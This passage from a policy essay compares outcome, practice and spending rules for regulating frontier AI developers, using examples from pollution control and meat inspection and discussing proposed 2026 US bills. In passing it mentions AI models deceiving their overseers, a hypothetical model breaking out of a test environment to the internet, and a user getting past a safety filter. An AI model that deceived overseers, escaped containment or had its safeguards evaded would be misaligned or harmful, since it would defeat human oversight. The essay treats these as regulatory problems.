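Rules can create such a field without making spending compulsory, as they did in pollution control. A review co-written by David Hounshell of Carnegie Mellon University used patents to trace the technology for controlling nitrogen oxides, another pollutant from power plants. In Japan, Germany and the United States, the innovations came only after governments had imposed strict regulation. Popp (2004), in *International Innovation and Diffusion of Air Pollution Control Technologies*, found that countries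 that regulated later relied on their own inventors as well as imported equipment, even for technologies that were already well developed abroad. American inventors built on the earlier foreign patents for nitrogen oxide controls. The scrubber rule also supported a busy field before 1990, although its inventors concentrated on cutting costs.

Inventions can come from outside the regulated companies. Lanoie and colleagues cite figures for the paper industry in which paper companies, chemical companies and equipment makers each held about a third of the environmental patents. A strict limit on what AI models may reveal could similarly create demand for other firms' filters or monitoring tools. A quota might bring those firms less business if developers could meet it entirely with their own staff.

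A spending rule would probably increase safety research, as China's tax reward did for research in general. But it would give developers less reason to work efficiently, much as American insurers had less reason to bargain with hospitals. If a developer under a $500 million quota found a way to run its safety tests for $100 million less, it would have to spend the savings on other safety work, whereas under an outcome rule it could keep the money. Spending the savings this way would at least produce more safety research, provided the developer chose useful projects.

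The case for a quota is stronger when nobody can yet measure the hazard. Instruments could detect sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides long before anyone had a good way to remove them, so inventors knew what they had to achieve. There is no comparable measure of whether a model is deceiving its overseers. Until there is, an outcome rule can't reward a developer for reducing deception. Developers could use quota money to pay people to develop such a measure, but the quota would support that work equally whether or not it succeeded.

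## Can the three kinds of rule be combined?

One law might need both an outcome rule for hazards that can be measured and a quota for those that can't. The US Department of Agriculture combined two kinds of rule for meat and poultry plants in 1996. It required plants to plan their own controls against contamination and follow daily cleaning procedures, and it limited how often their products could contain Salmonella, a bacterium that causes food poisoning.

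### Plans, cleaning and a limit on Salmonella

The department based each product's Salmonella limit on the national average. For ground beef it was 7.5 per cent of samples. Inspectors took 53 samples, and a plant passed if no more than five contained the bacterium. A plant that failed had to correct the problem, and if it failed again it had to reassess its hazard plan. After a third failure the department would withdraw its inspectors, which in practice closes a plant.

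Requiring three failures protected plants from bad luck. If samples are independent, a plant exactly at the limit passes one set of tests about 80 per cent of the time and has less than a 1 per cent chance of failing three sets in a row. A plant with Salmonella in 20 per cent of its beef would fail all three about 91 per cent of the time.

The parts of the rule supported each other. Many inspectors lacked the expertise to judge a hazard plan, but they could learn from a failed test that a plan wasn't working. The plant could then use the plan to look for the cause. Inspectors could check the cleaning procedures every day, without waiting for 53 samples.

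The economists Michael Ollinger and Danna Moore surveyed plants with a colleague and found that they spent about $380 million a year from 1996 to 2000 to comply with the rule, plus $570 million on long-term investments. Plants also invested $360 million in food safety that the rule did not require, so the rule wasn't the only pressure on them. Hazard plans and Salmonella limits took effect together at each plant, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a later fall in contamination.

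A court case soon removed the penalty for exceeding the limit. Supreme Beef, a Texas company that ground beef, failed its first set of tests when 47 per cent of samples contained Salmonella. It failed two more sets, and sued before the department could withdraw the inspectors. The company argued that the bacteria had arrived in meat it bought from slaughterhouses. In *Supreme Beef v. USDA* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that the limit was invalid. The law let the department act against insanitary conditions in a plant, but the test also counted contamination already in the meat when it arrived. The department kept testing, but it could no longer close a plant just for failing.

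The planning and cleaning duties survived because they had a firmer basis in the statute. An AI regulator could lose a similar case if it set a limit on results when its law authorised it only to regulate developers' practices.

### What the federal proposals combine

Congress has not yet passed a law governing frontier developers, but several proposals from 2026 combine required practices with some judgement about results. None sets a minimum share of spending for safety.

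| Proposal | Practices | Results | Who judges adequacy | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Safety frameworks, audits, reports on models and incidents | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk, for the largest developers | Licensed independent verifiers | Introduced in July; summary of an update in November |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports, human oversight | Models must meet government safety standards | Government | Discussion draft, 2 December |
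| MONITOR Act | Evaluation by independent verifiers | Models need approval before release | Government, using verifiers' work | New bill, early December |
| Senate talks | Design products with the aim of preventing catastrophe | Government could block models it judged unsafe | Undecided | No published text by mid-September |
| ARI blueprint | Safety frameworks, government inspections, reports on automated research | Thresholds based on model behaviour or test results | Government | Proposal from an advocacy group |

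The FRONTIER Act adds duties as companies get bigger. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July version, every developer that trains a frontier model must publish a report on it and tell the government about serious incidents. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and over $10 billion in spending must also hire a licensed independent verifier.

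The auditor checks only whether the developer follows its framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework and the developer's safeguards are good enough. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, compares the audit to a professor checking that a student has answered the question. The verifier has the harder job of judging whether the argument is sound. A developer whose framework required only ten easy questions about pathogens could therefore satisfy an auditor but should not satisfy a verifier. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, which might rule out one this weak.

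Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $200 billion a year, and its only danger is a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the verifier simply multiplied costs by probabilities, the model would pass with any yearly chance of disaster below 20 per cent. Britain's limit on a nuclear plant's risk to the public, by contrast, is 1 in 10,000 a year. The FRONTIER Act's standard lets a more useful model be more dangerous, even though the people who benefit may not be the ones at risk. A verifier could give deaths extra weight, but the definition doesn't require it.

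The bill's spending thresholds also count security and evaluation as part of a company's AI development spending. A company with $6 billion in revenue and $9.95 billion in development spending could therefore enter the top tier by paying $50 million for extra safety tests. Leaving safety work out of the total would remove that small penalty, but then the regulator would have to define safety work.

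If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. Renewal would require a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Fines for disobeying would reach $10 million per violation per day. The government could act before going to court, which it could not do under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated. Hashim calls that bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

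The bill has changed since July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the original as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The advocacy group ARI objected that the original overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Targeted News Service reported that Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised the full text later. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the new version would not override stronger state laws. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original, has not formally joined the new version. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes in January will have to start again.

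### Government inspectors or a general duty?

The SAFE AI Act relies more on government testing. On 19 November its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline that proposed safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers, and left states free to go further, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Targeted News Service reported that the discussion draft followed on 2 December. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

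The draft also comes closest to regulating spending, though it would allow limits on capabilities work rather than set a quota for safety work. According to Hashim and colleagues, the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how much they put into developing them. If CAISI capped the computing power used for new models, a company might move the spare computing power to safety research, but it could also use it to serve more customers. CAISI could also require set levels of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

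The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and developers might release several generations of models in that time. Standards take time to write, so a law would leave less of a gap if it started with a duty to report and added limits later.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been discussing a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block some unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in court. By mid-September, the senators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the tests.

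Such a duty to pursue a goal is mainly about conduct, though it can look like an outcome rule because it names the catastrophe to avoid. A developer could take every sensible precaution and still have an accident, or take none and avoid one by luck, so a court or agency would have to decide afterwards what a careful developer would have done. The duty could cover hazards that no list of practices anticipated, such as July's break-outs, but it would give developers little guidance in advance.

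ARI would have the government define good practice in more detail. Its blueprint covers developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. In their frameworks, these developers would have to address five dangers, including cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research, and state which test results would make them act. The government would set minimum standards for the frameworks and could never let safety margins fall below those of the previous cycle. If a developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would stop until they settled it.

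The rising standard prevents developers from weakening their promises, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. The blueprint also lets the government require all developers to adopt a stronger safeguard once one of them has demonstrated it. This spreads good methods but, as with pollution controls, gives developers a reason to hide expensive ones.

### Letting developers choose their regulator

Independent verifiers are a version of regulatory markets, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed for AI in 2023. A government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, which write the detailed practices. Each developer must hire one of these regulators, and the regulators compete for developers' business.

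Suppose the government allows a model to give testers no more than two of twenty laboratory steps towards a biological weapon. One private regulator might require its clients to filter training data and screen requests. Another might let its clients skip the filtering if they restricted the relevant features to vetted biologists. If both methods met the limit and the second cost less, developers would switch to the second regulator, and the first would have to improve its method. The government would get both an outcome rule and a practice rule without having to choose the practices itself.

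This depends on the government being able to measure the outcome. If it can't, developers can compare private regulators only by price, speed and strictness. The FRONTIER Act has this problem because tests can't measure its standard for acceptable risk. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods, subject to the Commerce Department's approval, so two licensed verifiers could reach different conclusions about the same model.

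King expects competition to reward quality, because no developer wants a verifier with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. Developers would avoid an incompetent verifier, but they might also avoid a thorough one, because it may be slow. If a month's delay costs a company $167 million in sales, and a strict verifier is 20 percentage points more likely to cause that delay, choosing a lenient verifier is worth about $33 million to the company, which could easily be more than the verifier's whole fee.

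The threat of losing its licence should discourage a verifier from being lenient. Under the bill, the government must revoke the licence if models the verifier approved turn out not to be acceptably safe, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer had failed to act. But even a dangerous developer will usually go years without a disaster, so the government would need to repeat some of the verifiers' tests to catch bad work sooner. Lawsuits might not help much either, because verifiers would have broad immunity except for wilful misconduct, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026).

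Gujarat largely solved a similar problem by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and rechecking their readings. ARI would adopt parts of that system. The government would do all the inspections at first. Once there were enough good verifiers for a given danger, a developer would choose one and the government would inspect as well. Eventually a second verifier, chosen by the government, would take over most of the government's inspections, and a marked disagreement between the two verifiers would prompt a review. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and verifiers whose work the public relied on would not have immunity. The government would always have the final say on whether a framework was adequate.

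ARI would also limit how much of a verifier's income could come from one developer, and would adjust that limit to the size of the market. There are so few developers that the limit can't be very strict. A verifier whose only clients were five developers paying equal amounts would lose 20 per cent of its income if one left.

Fatima Faisal Khan argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than creating a private industry to do it. That is a strong argument for starting with government inspectors, provided the government can hire them. The better argument for private verifiers is that the number of models and tests may outgrow the government's staff. Demand for private verifiers is already emerging. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has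 told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

### How a quota and a limit can help each other

The main weakness of an outcome rule is that it draws staff away from untested hazards, and none of these proposals uses a quota to correct this. In the earlier example of ten safety teams, a required score of 3 on the tested hazard left only one team for everything else, and total safety fell to 4.00.

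Suppose the law also required at least three teams on untested hazards. The developer could then comply only by hiring two more teams, for a total of nine on tested hazards and three on untested ones. Total safety would rise to 4.73. The limit would require the nine teams to produce a result, and the quota would stop the developer from meeting the limit by reassigning the other three.

This works only if the quota excludes work on any hazard that already has a legal limit. Otherwise, the developer could count work on the biological-weapons filter towards the quota, satisfy both rules with nine teams, and leave the untested hazards almost as neglected as before. The extra teams also cost money, and skilled safety researchers may be hard to find.

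### A layered rule from start to finish

A law could combine all three kinds of rule by applying each under a different condition. The rule below and its numbers are invented for illustration.

| Trigger | Duty | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a model with more than 10^25 operations | Publish and follow a safety framework, guard the model's files, and report any break-out within 72 hours | Practice |
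| A serious hazard has no reliable test | Devote 5 per cent of research computing power to such hazards and publish the work | Spending |
| With safeguards off, a model supplies more than 10 of 100 laboratory steps towards a biological weapon | With safeguards on, ten expert teams must fail to obtain any step in 40 hours each | Outcome |
| Someone gets past the safeguards after release | Close the gap within 48 hours | Outcome |
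| The developer misses that deadline, or the danger is imminent | Obey a government order to restrict the model, which a court reviews within two weeks | Emergency power |

A company starts training a large model in January and passes 10^25 operations in March. It updates its existing framework to cover the new model and tightens access to the model's files. In April the model breaks out of a test environment and reaches the internet. Nobody is hurt, but the company still has to report the incident within 72 hours. The regulator asks to see the logs and learns that the company skipped a check it had promised in its framework.

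The company must also meet its quota throughout the year, because nobody has a reliable test for whether a model is deceiving its overseers. If it uses 100,000 chips for research, it must use 5,000 of them to study hazards such as deception. Auditors check the computing logs and the published results. The company could still choose weak projects, and the rule has no good remedy for that beyond letting other researchers see the work.

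In May, government testers draw 100 laboratory steps from a secret pool. They use a version of the model without its filters or its training to refuse, so the company can't pass by teaching it to decline the questions. The model supplies 34 steps. This result triggers the limit on safeguards but doesn't prevent the model's release, because good safeguards might still keep the information from users. If the model had been weaker and supplied only six, the company could have released it without paying for the second test.

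Ten teams then attack the model with its safeguards on. They obtain three steps in a combined 400 hours, so the company can't release the model. Three weeks later, the company repeats the test with a better filter and new teams, and none of the teams succeeds. The company releases the model in June, but has to repeat both tests every six months and whenever it gives the model new tools.

In September a user posts a method that gets past the filter. The company has 48 hours to block it and takes four days. The regulator orders the company to switch off the model's biology features, but customers can still use the model to write software or translate documents. A judge reviews the order, and the company switches the features back on after another team tests the repair. It must also revise its framework to explain why its own monitoring missed the method.

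The quota for deception research could end once researchers develop a good test for deception. The regulator would first check whether separate teams get the same results and whether the test catches models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive. If the test passes both checks, a limit on deception would replace that part of the quota. The company shouldn't decide whether the test is good enough, since it might accept a poor one to get its 5,000 chips back.

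All this requires a regulator with skilled testers, computing auditors and lawyers, and it gives companies several definitions to contest. A developer whose model supplied 11 steps, for example, would dispute whether the eleventh counted. The law would also need to specify who is responsible for a model that passes from one company to another. A company that adapted someone else's published model and then failed the biology test might argue, as Supreme Beef did, that the danger was already there when the product arrived. The statute could prevent that dispute by making every company that releases a model responsible for the result, including abilities it didn't add.
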